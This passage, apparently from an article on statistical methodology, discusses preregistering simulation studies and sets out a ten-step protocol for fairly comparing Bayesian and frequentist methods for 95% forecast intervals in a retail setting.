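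Some researchers already publish their protocol before running their simulations. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* is an example, with 1,500 simulations planned per setting.

Registration works less well for simulations than for clinical trials because a researcher can secretly rerun a simulation until it gives the desired result and only then register the plan. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that nobody yet knows how well protocols prevent such practices in simulation studies. They still favour protocols because these make the work more transparent. Sharing code gives further protection, because a sceptic can change the settings and check whether the result still holds. Simulated data raise no privacy concerns, so there is seldom a good reason to withhold them.

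### A protocol

A retail chain that wants to choose between a Bayesian and a frequentist method for making 95% intervals could proceed as follows:

1. Define the forecast and its use. State what the intervals predict and how far ahead, and choose the main measure according to what a miss costs.
2. List what each method may know on the day of the forecast. Build the informative prior from earlier data only, and add a second Bayesian run with a default prior.
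3. Choose the strongest available method from each school, plus the default that most people use. Ask someone who favours each method to set it up, and give each of them the same time and the same practice data.
4. Test the code on problems with known answers. For a normal sample, the t interval and the Bayesian interval under the prior 1/σ must agree. With parameters drawn from a proper prior, the Bayesian interval's average coverage must be 95%.
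5. Simulate from a grid of fixed parameter values that extends at least three prior standard deviations either side of the prior's centre. Include some processes that none of the models describes correctly.
6. Give every method the same datasets, at least 2,000 per setting, and a fallback for failed fits.
7. Register all of this before the main run, and hide the names of the methods until the analysis is complete.
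8. For every setting, report coverage with its standard error, misses above and below the interval, average width and the interval score. Report coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals.
9. Repeat the comparison on real sales from many shops and several different periods, using forecasts made without the later data. Calculate the standard errors by treating each period as one unit, because a recession or a hot summer affects all the shops at once.
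10. Publish the code, the data and the results for every setting, including those where the favoured method lost.

This protocol can't remove the unfairness in the choice of test cases. Reporting results separately for every parameter value avoids naming a winner, but the chain has to pick one method. To do so, it must judge how often the true values will be far from the prior's centre, and that judgement is itself a prior. Past records can inform it, as thousands of old meta-analyses do for a new one, but only if the next case resembles the earlier ones.
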